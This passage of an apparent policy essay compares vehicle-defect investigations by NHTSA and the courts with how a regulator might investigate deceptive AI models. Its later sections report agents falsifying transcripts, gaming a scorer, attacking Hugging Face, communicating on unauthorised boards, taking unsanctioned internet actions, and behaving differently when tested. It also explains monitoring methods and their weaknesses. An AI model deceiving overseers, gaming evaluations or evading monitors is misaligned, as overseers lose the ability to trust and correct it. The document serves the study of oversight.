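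Investigators compared Autopilot's design with those of competing systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned off its automatic steering, whereas the competing systems they tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot therefore discouraged drivers from staying involved, and its name suggested they did not need to. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that Tesla's weak checks on driver attention did not suit a system that let drivers leave so much to it. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role.

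The agency presented its findings to Tesla in a series of meetings starting in October 2023. On 12 December, 28 months after the investigation opened, Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles. The preliminary evaluation took 299 days and the engineering analysis took 687, both well over their time goals.

People who oversee AI agents can become inattentive in a similar way. An engineer who approves every action without reading it meets a formal supervision requirement, as the drivers did by holding the wheel. If such an engineer believed an agent's false report, investigators should examine whether the product made careful checking slow or inconvenient. That could explain why the deception succeeded, but not why the agent made the false statement.

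### Checking whether the remedy worked

On the day it closed the Autopilot case, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall has fixed the problem. Tesla's remedy was a software update with larger warnings, stricter attention checks, and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed them. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update.

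NHTSA had reviewed company reports for the year to August 2023, which included 216 such crashes, or 18 a month. There were 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. This apparent large improvement was uncertain because the count was preliminary and many cars did not have the update for the whole period. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), how many miles cars had driven each week on Autopilot, with and without the update.

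The agency also tested the update. When investigators covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began. A new setting was meant to stop drivers from turning off the automated steering without realising it. On cars already on the road, it was off by default, and drivers could change it while driving.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query about Waymo, whose driverless taxis had passed stopped school buses. Waymo had finished updating the software in all affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after that date. A software update can reach every vehicle without correcting the behaviour. For the same reason, an AI developer that retrained a model to stop it inventing log entries would need to keep looking for invented entries afterwards.

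### The Full Self-Driving investigations

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) handles more of the driving than Autopilot, including turns and traffic lights, but drivers still have to supervise it. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of how FSD performs in glare, fog and other low-visibility conditions. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis 517 days later, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

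The main question is whether the system can detect when its cameras' view is no longer clear enough and warn the driver in time. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that NHTSA had linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was reviewing six more crashes. Tesla's own analysis indicated that a newer version of the software might have made a difference in three of the nine. On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla another list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*.

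As in the first Autopilot case, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists no complaints from owners. The evidence came from the media and from crash reports that companies must file, so the investigation depends on those reports being complete. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an administrative investigation into why Tesla had filed some of them late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. If reports are still missing, the count of nine incidents may be too low.

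A separate preliminary evaluation, from October 2025, concerns traffic offences such as running red lights and driving in the wrong lane. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were hurt, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In this case some owners had complained, and a few said Tesla had neither fixed nor acknowledged the problem.

FSD's role in a particular crash is often hard to determine. In July 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates individual accidents, confirmed that a driver had overridden the system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). On 13 October, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver told investigators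 he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Nobody had independently confirmed this, and he had an obvious reason to blame the software. The car's logs could show whether his account was true.

### The GM ignition switch

In the 2000s, General Motors (GM) fitted some small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

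NHTSA had come close to investigating years earlier. In September 2007, the head of its complaint-screening division proposed an investigation of airbags that had failed to inflate in Cobalts and Ions. The evidence was 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports, according to documents that a U.S. House committee released in 2014. A panel reviewed the proposal in November and decided that the data showed no clear trend. Staff looked at the Cobalt's airbags again in 2010, but the agency still did not open an investigation.

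NHTSA later explained that the Cobalt had more airbag complaints than the average small car but was not an outlier. The numbers were also hard to interpret because airbags are designed not to inflate in some crashes. But the agency already had evidence of the cause. In October 2006, two teenagers died in Wisconsin when their Cobalt ran off a road and hit trees, and its airbags did not inflate. A state trooper and a team working for NHTSA each reported that the ignition was in the "accessory" position. They also cited a GM bulletin warning dealers that the key could turn by accident.

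Staff did not connect the airbag failures to the ignition switching off. They believed that the airbags stored enough power to work for up to a minute afterwards. Complaints about engines cutting out, of which *The New York Times* later counted more than 260, were in a different category from complaints about airbags. GM made the problem harder to find by improving the ignition switch in 2006 without changing its part number, so anyone comparing older and newer cars would have thought they had the same part.

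The agency compared the wrong rate, that of crashes in which the airbags did not inflate. Many cars have some of these crashes, but very few should have crashes in which the airbags fail and the key has moved to "accessory". Reviewers of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine looked for clots combined with low platelets, and that combination made six cases alarming. A similar search here might have needed only two or three crashes to raise concern. AI investigators could make the same mistake if one team handled false progress reports, another handled disabled monitoring, and nobody checked whether the two occurred in the same sessions. A developer that changed a model without giving it a new version number would cause the same confusion as GM did when it changed a part but kept the part number.

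### What the auditors found

In 2011, before the GM recall, an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the NHTSA panel choosing which cases to investigate did not thoroughly record its reasons (Scovel, 2014, *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects*). The agency responded by requiring minutes and labeling each rejected case either "minimal hazard indicated" or "no actionable trend indicated". Scovel cautioned the Senate that these changes would help only if staff used them consistently.

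The 2023 audit found that 74 of the 182 issues under review in September 2021 lacked the score that staff were supposed to use to rank them. Some of those 74 were about fires and fuel leaks. The auditors also followed the two highest-ranked issues in each of five divisions. More than eight months later, five of the ten were still under review. Three of those five had red scores, but NHTSA had not opened an investigation.

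The investigations that did open were slow. The auditors sampled 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and eight from 2021, and 33 of the 35 missed their time goals:

| Type of investigation | Goal (days) | Average for 2018–2019 (days) | Average for 2021 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Petition | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |
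| Recall query | 120 | 488 | None sampled |
| Late or missing company data | 120 | 1,053 | None sampled |

NHTSA had no time goal for investigations of late or missing company data, so the auditors applied the 120-day goal it used elsewhere. The 2021 figures look better, but half of those cases and 11 of the 27 older ones were still open when the auditors did their analysis, so the final averages must be higher. The one 2021 case that met its goal appears to be the engineering analysis.

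The office kept opening about 17 or 18 preliminary evaluations a year even as the divisions that investigate defects, track trends and manage recalls grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021. It can reasonably defend this record by pointing to informal talks with manufacturers, which often produce recalls without an investigation, but staff did not have to keep records of those talks. In one case, the office decided against an investigation because it expected the manufacturer to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember discussing the problem.

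NHTSA accepted most of the auditors' 12 recommendations. It rejected one, to adopt a consistent procedure for negotiating with manufacturers, but agreed to record the outcomes of negotiations. An AI regulator would probably also settle many cases informally, because developers can change a model much faster than a regulator can prove anything about it. The regulator should at least record what the developer promised and the date of its own follow-up check.

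### The Audi 5000

NHTSA also has to avoid treating a surge of complaints as proof of a defect. In the 1980s, drivers of the Audi 5000 reported that their cars had shot forwards or backwards by themselves, often just after they shifted out of park. Many insisted they had been pressing the brake. In November 1986, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast their stories and showed a car that an expert had rigged to accelerate without anyone touching the pedal. Complaints surged, and Audi's US sales collapsed over the next few years.

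A 1989 study for NHTSA concluded that most of these drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The brakes could hold these cars still even at full throttle, so a car should not have moved if its driver was pressing the brake hard. Inspections after the crashes generally found nothing wrong with the brakes. Drivers could sincerely believe they had pressed the correct pedal, so hundreds of consistent accounts did not make the mechanical explanation more likely.

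The car's design may still have contributed. The study found that a faulty idle control could make some Audis surge briefly, which might have startled drivers into pressing the wrong pedal. The pedals were also arranged differently from those in most American cars. In 1987, Audi recalled about 250,000 cars to add a lock that kept the car in "park" until the driver pressed the brake. The lock made pressing the wrong pedal much less likely, whatever its cause.

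Dismissing all later complaints of this kind as pedal errors would have been wrong. When Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration two decades later, some had floor mats that trapped the accelerator, and others had pedals that stuck. Toyota told the public in 2009 that it had addressed the root cause, but it had left out some cars with the same floor-mat problem and was hiding the sticking pedals from NHTSA. Scovel testified that investigators reviewed about 400,000 documents and interviewed more than 100 people to establish this. In 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public and the regulator, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 billion.

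## Proving that a defect exists

Most manufacturers agree to a recall before NHTSA has to prove anything. If one refuses, the government may have to persuade a judge that the vehicle has a defect and that the defect affects safety.

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 covers defects "related to motor vehicle safety", meaning those that create an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury when an accident happens. It defines "defect" to include any defect in "performance, construction, components, or materials", a definition that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, called circular in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1988). That court has supplied most of the term's meaning in a series of cases against General Motors.

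NHTSA's conclusion did not bind the judges in these cases. They considered the evidence afresh, and the government had to show that a defect was more likely than not. That is a higher standard than the reasonable possibility that justifies a drug warning in the EU.

### The broken wheels

GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks in the 1960s with a type of wheel that could suddenly break. It blamed the failures on owners overloading the trucks, often with campers, and offered free replacement wheels for trucks that carried campers or other special bodies. In 1970 NHTSA's predecessor ordered GM to warn the remaining owners too, and GM refused.

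The government gave the court sworn statements from 160 owners, who described 436 broken wheels. A statistician estimated that the count would have been 1,503 if the government had contacted every owner it knew of. GM had fitted 810,000 of these wheels, so even the higher figure was about one wheel in 540.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". The court rejected the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures proved a defect, whatever their cause. It also rejected GM's argument that only failures within its weight limits should count.

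"Significant" here means more than trivial. The judges said the number of failures that counts as significant would depend on how often the part failed, how often comparable parts failed, and how important the part was to safety. It would not normally be a large percentage of the parts sold. Honigman's *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, describes the same approach today, with no minimum number of incidents and fewer needed when the fault is more dangerous.

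"Normal operation" includes misuse that a manufacturer should expect. Everyone in the case knew that people sometimes overload trucks, and GM had encouraged them to. A metal plate on each truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, although the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. A Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a boat. But GM would not be responsible for gross abuse that it could not have foreseen, or for parts that wore out with age.

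The government had to show a significant number of failures that age and wear did not explain, but it did not have to find an engineering cause, such as weak metal. The court would then presume that the failures had happened in normal operation unless GM proved gross abuse. Some owners' statements described very heavy loads, including one truck that weighed 9,700 pounds with its cargo. The appeals court therefore sent the case back for a possible trial, without deciding whether the wheels were defective.

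### When a risk is unreasonable

The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977) concerned the pitman arm, part of the steering in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. GM accepted that the arm was defective but argued that it broke only under heavy stress, typically during parking, and that losing the steering at such low speeds was not dangerous. It pointed out that nobody had reported a death or injury. Its expert calculated that about 40,000 of the cars were still in use and that the chance of even one death in their remaining years was below 1%.

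The appeals court ruled that the government should have won without a trial. GM had sold six times as many replacement arms for these cars as for those of adjacent years. Arms had broken while people were driving, and a driver could not control the car once its arm broke. Those undisputed facts were enough to prove an unreasonable risk, even though the one driver who testified about a failure had not been hurt.

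Judge Leventhal, who had written the wheels decision, dissented in part. He thought GM should have a chance to prove the failures harmless but had not done so, because it had relied on a lack of complaints instead of collecting data from its dealers and customers. He distinguished the occasional "lemon", which every factory produces, from a systematic defect in a whole class of cars. A systematic defect might show up as an unusually high failure rate or in tests under ordinary conditions. If it affected a vital part of a new car, he would not wait to see how many people it hurt. His opinion is not binding, but it is the more useful of the two for AI because it explains how a manufacturer could answer the charge.

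### The X-cars, and why the government lost

In the 1988 case, NHTSA claimed that the rear wheels of GM's 1980 X-cars, a family of front-wheel-drive models, locked too early when drivers braked, which could make the cars spin. The agency had more than 4,000 complaints. Twelve drivers testified, and all of them had experienced this more than once in an X-car and never in any other car. The government lost after a 113-day trial and lost again on appeal.

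The government's main difficulty was that a skid, unlike a broken wheel, does not show that anything is wrong with the car. Any car will skid if the driver brakes hard enough for the conditions, and 82.5% of the reported skids happened on wet, snowy or icy roads. The government had to show that the wheels had locked when a sound car's wheels would not have. The D.C. Circuit agreed with the trial judge that the drivers, however honest and experienced, could not have known this.

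GM and NHTSA had also tested 302 X-cars and 528 comparable cars. The X-cars were no more likely to lock their rear wheels first, and no test found a mechanical cause or reproduced what the drivers had described.

NHTSA had weakened its own evidence as well. In January 1983 it gave television networks a film of an X-car spinning out of control, and about 53 million people saw it. It did not tell the networks that the test driver had been instructed not to correct the skid. By releasing the film, NHTSA caused stimulated reporting. GM and NHTSA received more reports in the next two weeks than in the previous three and a half years, and 91% of the complaints NHTSA sampled mentioned the publicity.

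The government also had internal documents, including one in which a senior GM engineer asked, "How can GM put out such a system?" The trial judge said that the documents might have shown what GM knew if the government had first proved a defect, but could not replace that proof. A worried message from an engineer at an AI company would have the same limitation.

In a narrow ruling, the appeals court said that complaints alone might prove a defect in another case and that NHTSA did not have to supply an engineering explanation. But where the rest of the evidence was circumstantial, a judge could count the lack of an explanation against the government.

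### ARC's airbag inflators

An inflator is the metal canister that fills an airbag with gas. In rare cases, inflators made by ARC Automotive of Tennessee have burst in a crash and thrown pieces of metal at the people in the car. By 2023 these bursts had killed two people in the United States and Canada and injured at least seven others, according to TRT World's *More than 30 million US drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*. NHTSA had been investigating since 2015. It asked ARC to recall 67 million inflators, a number it later lowered to about 50 million. ARC refused, and in 2023 NHTSA issued an initial decision that the inflators were defective.

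ARC replied that nobody had found a root cause or a defect common to all the inflators. It called the ruptures "one-off" manufacturing errors, which carmakers had dealt with by recalling the affected batches. Several carmakers added that millions of the inflators in their own vehicles had produced no ruptures. According to CBT News, NHTSA answered that the only way to find out which inflators would rupture was to wait for a crash, and that the law did not permit that risk.

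Most airbags never go off, and an inflator that has never fired has not been shown to be safe. Dividing the nine deaths and injuries by all 50 million inflators, which gives about one in 5.6 million, therefore understates the failure rate. If one in 20 had fired (an invented figure), the rate would be about one for every 280,000 that did. That is still far lower than the rate for GM's wheels, but a part meant to save lives should almost never kill anyone.

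NHTSA therefore has a good answer to the objection that the ruptures are too few, but a weaker one to the objection that they do not show a defect in all 50 million parts. Because hundreds of wheels had broken, the court could judge the wheels by their record without knowing why they broke. A handful of ruptures reveals little about the other inflators unless they share something with the ones that ruptured, such as a production fault. The law may not require NHTSA to identify a cause, but without one it could have trouble justifying a recall of this size.

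In 2024 NHTSA first stood by its decision, saying that the Act "does not allow such a defect to go unaddressed" (ABC News, *US stands by decision that 50 million air bag inflators are dangerous*). That December it backed away after the industry questioned whether all the inflators were defective (Butler Eagle, *U.S. retreats from massive air bag recall*). It said that the scope of any recall needed further investigation and planned to send ARC and the carmakers more questions (Fortune, 2024).

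NHTSA had still not ordered a recall of ARC inflators by 29 April 2026, when it ordered a recall of another company's inflators. Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* describes that order as the agency's first recall order in decades. ClubAlfa's *The unintended "explosive" legacy of the Hyundai Elantra* reports that Hyundai has recalled some 2015 Elantras with ARC inflators because the propellant was not dense enough, although Hyundai had not confirmed any ruptures.

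The April order concerned replacement inflators marked DTN60DB, which importers had probably brought into the country illegally. NHTSA knew of twelve ruptures, which had killed ten people and severely injured two, but it did not know how many of the inflators were in use. The Chinese company that appeared to have made them said they might be counterfeit, but NHTSA held that this did not affect whether they were defective, according to WTKR's *Federal ban targets defective Chinese air bag inflators linked to 10 deaths*. NHTSA issued its final decision 23 days after publishing its initial one. All the known ruptures had been in two car models, and NHTSA warned that other models could be at risk. In August one of the inflators killed a driver in a third model, Rambler Texas Media's *Air bag inflator kills 11th person* (2026) reported.

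A regulator can therefore sometimes prove a defect without knowing the failure rate or even who made the product. The defect was easier to prove in this case because nearly every known rupture was fatal and no established manufacturer was defending the part.

### Many copies of one model

Product-safety lawyers distinguish between design defects and manufacturing defects. A design defect is part of a product's plan, so every unit has it, while a manufacturing defect affects only units the factory made incorrectly. ARC denies that its inflators have a safety defect. It blames the ruptures on isolated production errors, which would affect only some units. NHTSA has difficulty connecting the few inflators that burst with the millions that have not.

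An AI regulator would have less trouble proving that a defect exists, because all copies of one version of a model share the same weights. If investigators can reproduce a deception by replaying the model, they have found something like a design defect, and the developer could not argue that the other copies were sound.

The copies would still behave differently, because a model's output depends partly on chance and partly on its context. Suppose that in 3 of 100 replays, an agent claims to have run a test that it did not run. The 97 honest runs come from the same model, and are much like the many turns that a Cadillac's steering arm survived before it broke.

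A developer could still make a version of ARC's argument by claiming that the customer's instructions or the software connected to the model caused the false report. The customer might also have trained the model further, which changes its weights and arguably makes it a different product. The wheels decision allows for such arguments, since a manufacturer can limit a defect finding by proving that failures occur only in one distinct kind of use, such as in police cars. A finding about an AI model might likewise cover only agents that work unsupervised for hours and can edit their own logs.

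### A significant number of deceptions

The considerations from the wheels case would help a regulator decide whether a model had deceived its overseers often enough. In this invented example, one model has two faults:

| What the model does | Rate per relevant task | Comparable models | Relevant tasks per month | Episodes per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a safety test that it did not run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 | 20 |
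| Reports that it has finished a minor edit when it has not | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 | 4 million | 20,000 |

The second fault is far more common, but the first is the better candidate for a finding because it is 20 times as frequent as in comparable models and people rely on safety tests to prevent harm. The regulator should use rates rather than counts, because investigators can produce as many episodes as they like by running more replays. Twelve deceptions in 1,000 runs and 12,000 in a million are both a rate of 1.2%, though the larger test measures it more precisely.

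The strongest argument against such findings is that every advanced model would probably count as defective, since any model may eventually deceive someone if it performs enough tasks. The X-cars were not found defective largely because other cars behaved the same way. A developer could fairly ask why the regulator singled out its model for a fault the whole industry shares.

But comparison with other products is only one consideration, and a dangerous fault does not become acceptable because every company has it. The Act also lets NHTSA take action without proving a defect when a vehicle fails a written safety standard. At the time of the X-car case, the brake standard limited stopping distance but did not specify which wheels should lock first. Shortly before the trial ended, NHTSA proposed a standard requiring the front wheels to lock first. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum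 rate of false safety reports in a specified test. Developers might train their models to pass that test without fixing the problem in ordinary use, so the regulator would also need to keep the power to find defects.

### Normal use, cause and risk

Normal use of an AI model would include the careless things people predictably do with it, such as giving vague instructions, setting impossible deadlines and approving actions without reading them. If a developer advertised an agent for unattended overnight work, it could hardly call the lack of supervision abuse, just as GM could hardly call it abuse to carry loads its own plate appeared to allow. A user who ordered the agent to forge a log, or retrained it to lie, would be a better example of gross abuse. The developer should have to prove such abuse, because it usually holds the logs.

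A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. GM had sent truck owners letters about the danger of overloading, but the D.C. Circuit held that these were no defence, partly because they blamed certain uses and did not admit any defect in the wheels.

Laboratory tests would count as evidence of a defect if their conditions were realistic. If evaluators threaten a model with deletion unless it lies, the result can show that the model is capable of deception, but not that it deceives people in normal use. But if a developer routinely asks a model to help test its own safeguards, that is normal use, even though no customer is involved.

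If the regulator did not have to prove cause, it would not have to identify the training data or the part of the network responsible for the behaviour. How much this helped would depend on the evidence. A false statement is like a skid because it can have many causes, and the person who was misled often cannot tell which one applies. A regulator with 4,000 complaints that a model had "lied" could therefore lose as NHTSA did. An agent that alters a disputed log entry after someone asks about it is much more like a broken wheel, because there are fewer other explanations for what happened.

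The fault would also be harder to correct if its cause were unknown. Vehicle law lets a manufacturer replace a vehicle or refund its price instead of repairing it. An AI developer could similarly withdraw the faulty version and restore an earlier one.

The steering case suggests a way to decide which deceptions create an unreasonable risk. According to *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's trial decision in the X-car case, the effect of the steering case is that a defect that causes a loss of control is presumed to create an unreasonable risk. An overseer who wrongly believes that the monitoring is on has also lost some control. A regulator could presume that deception about monitoring or safety tests is an unreasonable risk, and let the developer try to prove otherwise, as Leventhal would have let GM do. The developer's best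 reply would be that other safeguards remained in place. An AI developer may have a second monitor that catches the problem, whereas a driver who loses the steering may have only a second or two to react.

### Whether a finding needs proof of intent

A car has no intentions, so vehicle law never had to cover whether a defect was deliberate. Many people would say that deception has to be deliberate, because otherwise it is just an error.

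There is a practical argument for requiring intent as well. Suppose two models each falsely report the results of 1% of their safety tests. The first does so because it loses track of long tasks, and a better memory would fix it. The second does so because false reports help it complete its task. If its developer blocks one kind of false report, it may find another, and it may behave well whenever it detects a test. A finding that treated the two models alike could lead to the wrong remedy and understate the danger of the second. It could also turn every common error into an accusation of deception.

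The argument against requiring intent is that the overseer is misled either way. Investigators have no agreed way to establish what a model intended, and a model's own account of its reasons may be unreliable, so a developer could dispute intent indefinitely while the model stayed in use. The D.C. Circuit faced a similar dispute when GM tried to apply rules from injury lawsuits, in which an owner's misuse could defeat the claim. The court rejected GM's argument, reasoning that the Act was meant to prevent accidents, so rules about who should pay for them did not control what counted as a defect.

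The second argument is stronger for deciding whether to restrict a model, and the first for deciding how to repair it. A regulator could therefore make a finding without proof of intent, but require more than a false statement. It could check whether the model had information that contradicted the statement, and whether most of its errors ran in the same direction. A confused model should sometimes report that a test failed when the test had passed, so if 96 of 100 false reports claimed success, random confusion would be a poor explanation. The model might still not aim to mislead anyone, because training could have made it too optimistic, but its overseers would have good reason not to rely on its reports. The finding should then state that the model "misleads its overseers", which is accurate whether or not the model meant to.

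Vehicle law sometimes considers what the manufacturer knew. In the X-car case, the government sued under a provision that applies when a manufacturer learns of a safety defect and fails to report and correct it. Under a separate provision, NHTSA can order a recall once it determines that a defect exists. An AI law could separate the two questions in the same way. The regulator would not have to prove what the developer's staff knew unless it accused the developer of hiding the problem. It could then use emails and test results as evidence, without settling what the model intended.

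## Investigating a model after a deception signal

If the developer has kept the model and a record of the incident, an investigator can put the model in nearly the same situation a thousand times to see how often the suspected deception recurs. A doctor who suspects that a drug damaged a patient's liver cannot keep giving the patient the drug to see how often the damage returns. The investigator can also read everything the model did, change one circumstance and try again, compare versions of the model, and examine its internal computations. In principle, this should make deception easier to study than a drug's side effects, but in the largest investigation of 2026, the investigators could not rerun the model behind most of the agents involved.

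### Replaying an incident

To replay an incident, an investigator restores the model, its instructions, files and tools to a recorded starting point, then lets the model continue from there many times, because results vary by chance. Suppose an agent once claimed to have run a safety test that it had skipped. If it makes the same false claim in 60 of 1,000 replays, the rate of that claim under those conditions is about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 8%.

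Even if the false claim never recurs in replays, the model may still make such claims at a low rate. When an event doesn't occur in n independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A thousand replays without a false claim are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a model handling a million such tasks a month would make 3,000 false claims.

The measured rate of lying also depends on where the replay starts. If the investigator restarts the agent just after it has skipped the test, it may lie in half of the replays. But if agents skip the test in only one task in 200, the overall rate is one in 400 tasks. Investigators can learn what the model does after skipping the test by starting there, but they need to start earlier to learn how often it gets to that point.

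Replays become more informative when the investigator changes one condition at a time. In this invented example, each row has 500 replays:

| Condition | False claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original incident | 30 | 6.0% |
| Without the deadline | 28 | 5.6% |
| With a clearer error message | 29 | 5.8% |
| After telling the agent that an engineer will repeat the test | 5 | 1.0% |

The deadline and the unclear error message made almost no difference, so probably neither caused the false claims. Warning the agent of a check reduced the rate of false claims by five percentage points, with an interval from about three to seven. If the agent had just lost track of its work, the warning should not have helped. But the warning might have made it reread the log more carefully, so the investigator would want another set of replays that asked for care without mentioning a check.

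Some incidents are hard to recreate. An agent may have been responding to other agents or to websites that have since changed, and nobody should repeat an attack on a real company. Investigators then have to build a simulation, but a deceptive model could look honest in it if it recognises the simulation as a test. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that models behaved less deceptively when they thought someone was evaluating them.

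If a model thinks the victims in a replay are fictional, the replay may instead overstate how willing the model would be to harm real ones. In one of Anthropic's incidents in 2026, a model attacked real computers partly because it had concluded that they were part of an exercise. An investigator should therefore vary how realistic the simulation looks and check whether the results change.

### Reasoning text and internal activations

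Many models write out reasoning before they act. This reasoning can reveal a motive that the actions alone would leave uncertain, such as a plan to hide a failed test, but it can also be incomplete. When Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them.

Training can make the reasoning even less revealing. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that if they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A developer that trained away every suspicious sentence could therefore destroy useful evidence and leave the behaviour in place. Before treating innocent-looking reasoning as a good sign, an investigator needs to know whether the developer trained the model on its reasoning text.

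Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. Researchers can train a detector on the activations from honest and deceptive answers, then apply it to a disputed answer. In 2025 a team at Apollo Research built such detectors for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the detectors caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in the team's tests. The team still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

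When deception is rare, most of the responses a detector flags can be false alarms. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag about 1,094 out of 100,000, and only about 95 of those will be deceptive. The detector is therefore more useful for choosing which logs to read, or for adding to other evidence about an incident, than for proving deception by itself.

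Investigators can also alter activations during a replay. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This is a promising way to deal with test recognition, but changing a model's internal computations may have other effects, so the altered model's behaviour only approximates the original's in ordinary use.

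### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The July breach of Hugging Face gave outside investigators a rare look at a developer's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices in July and August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

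METR's investigators interviewed nine researchers and had about 1,300 agent transcripts with reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material. OpenAI set the period and could remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

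If the investigators had seen only OpenAI's first selection of transcripts, they would have missed the strongest evidence of deception. OpenAI initially supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check indicated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators did not learn that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts until the third visit, when they had a nearly complete set.

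OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had given them hacking problems, some of which were accidentally impossible. When agents could not solve a problem legitimately, they looked for other ways to get a passing score.

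Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face more to learn how the automatic scorer worked than to steal answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour supports this. It classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. But the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the two motives often overlapped.

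The agents also tampered with records to fool the scorer. They had read a published paper about the test and believed the scorer would search their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI was not running any such check. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, though all those the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to prepare to deceive an evaluator, so most of these cases would count as near misses under the case definition suggested earlier. The investigators found little reasoning about hiding from people, but could not rule out more subtle concealment.

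Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious submission. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. A later inquiry could reduce this problem by giving the same transcripts to models from different developers and having people check a random sample.

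The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not replay the incident. The agreed scope also excluded whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

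The inquiry therefore established in great detail what happened in one event, but gave only partial evidence of how the models tend to behave. The 700 attackers were not 700 independent tests, because they read the same messages and took assignments from one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack once it began. That is strong evidence of how these models behaved in that group, but it doesn't show how often an agent working alone would attack a company.

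Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been creating unauthorised message boards since at least May, which suggests a broader tendency to communicate without permission. Investigators could test how much the group influenced the agents by replaying the same impossible problem with some agents that have no message board, some that see messages encouraging an attack, and some that see messages urging them to stop.

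### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to measuring a tendency, because it had run similar tasks many times before it noticed a problem. On 28 July, three days after the misconduct began, its security team detected unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the evaluation within an hour of the alert.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, so the runs divide as follows:

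| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
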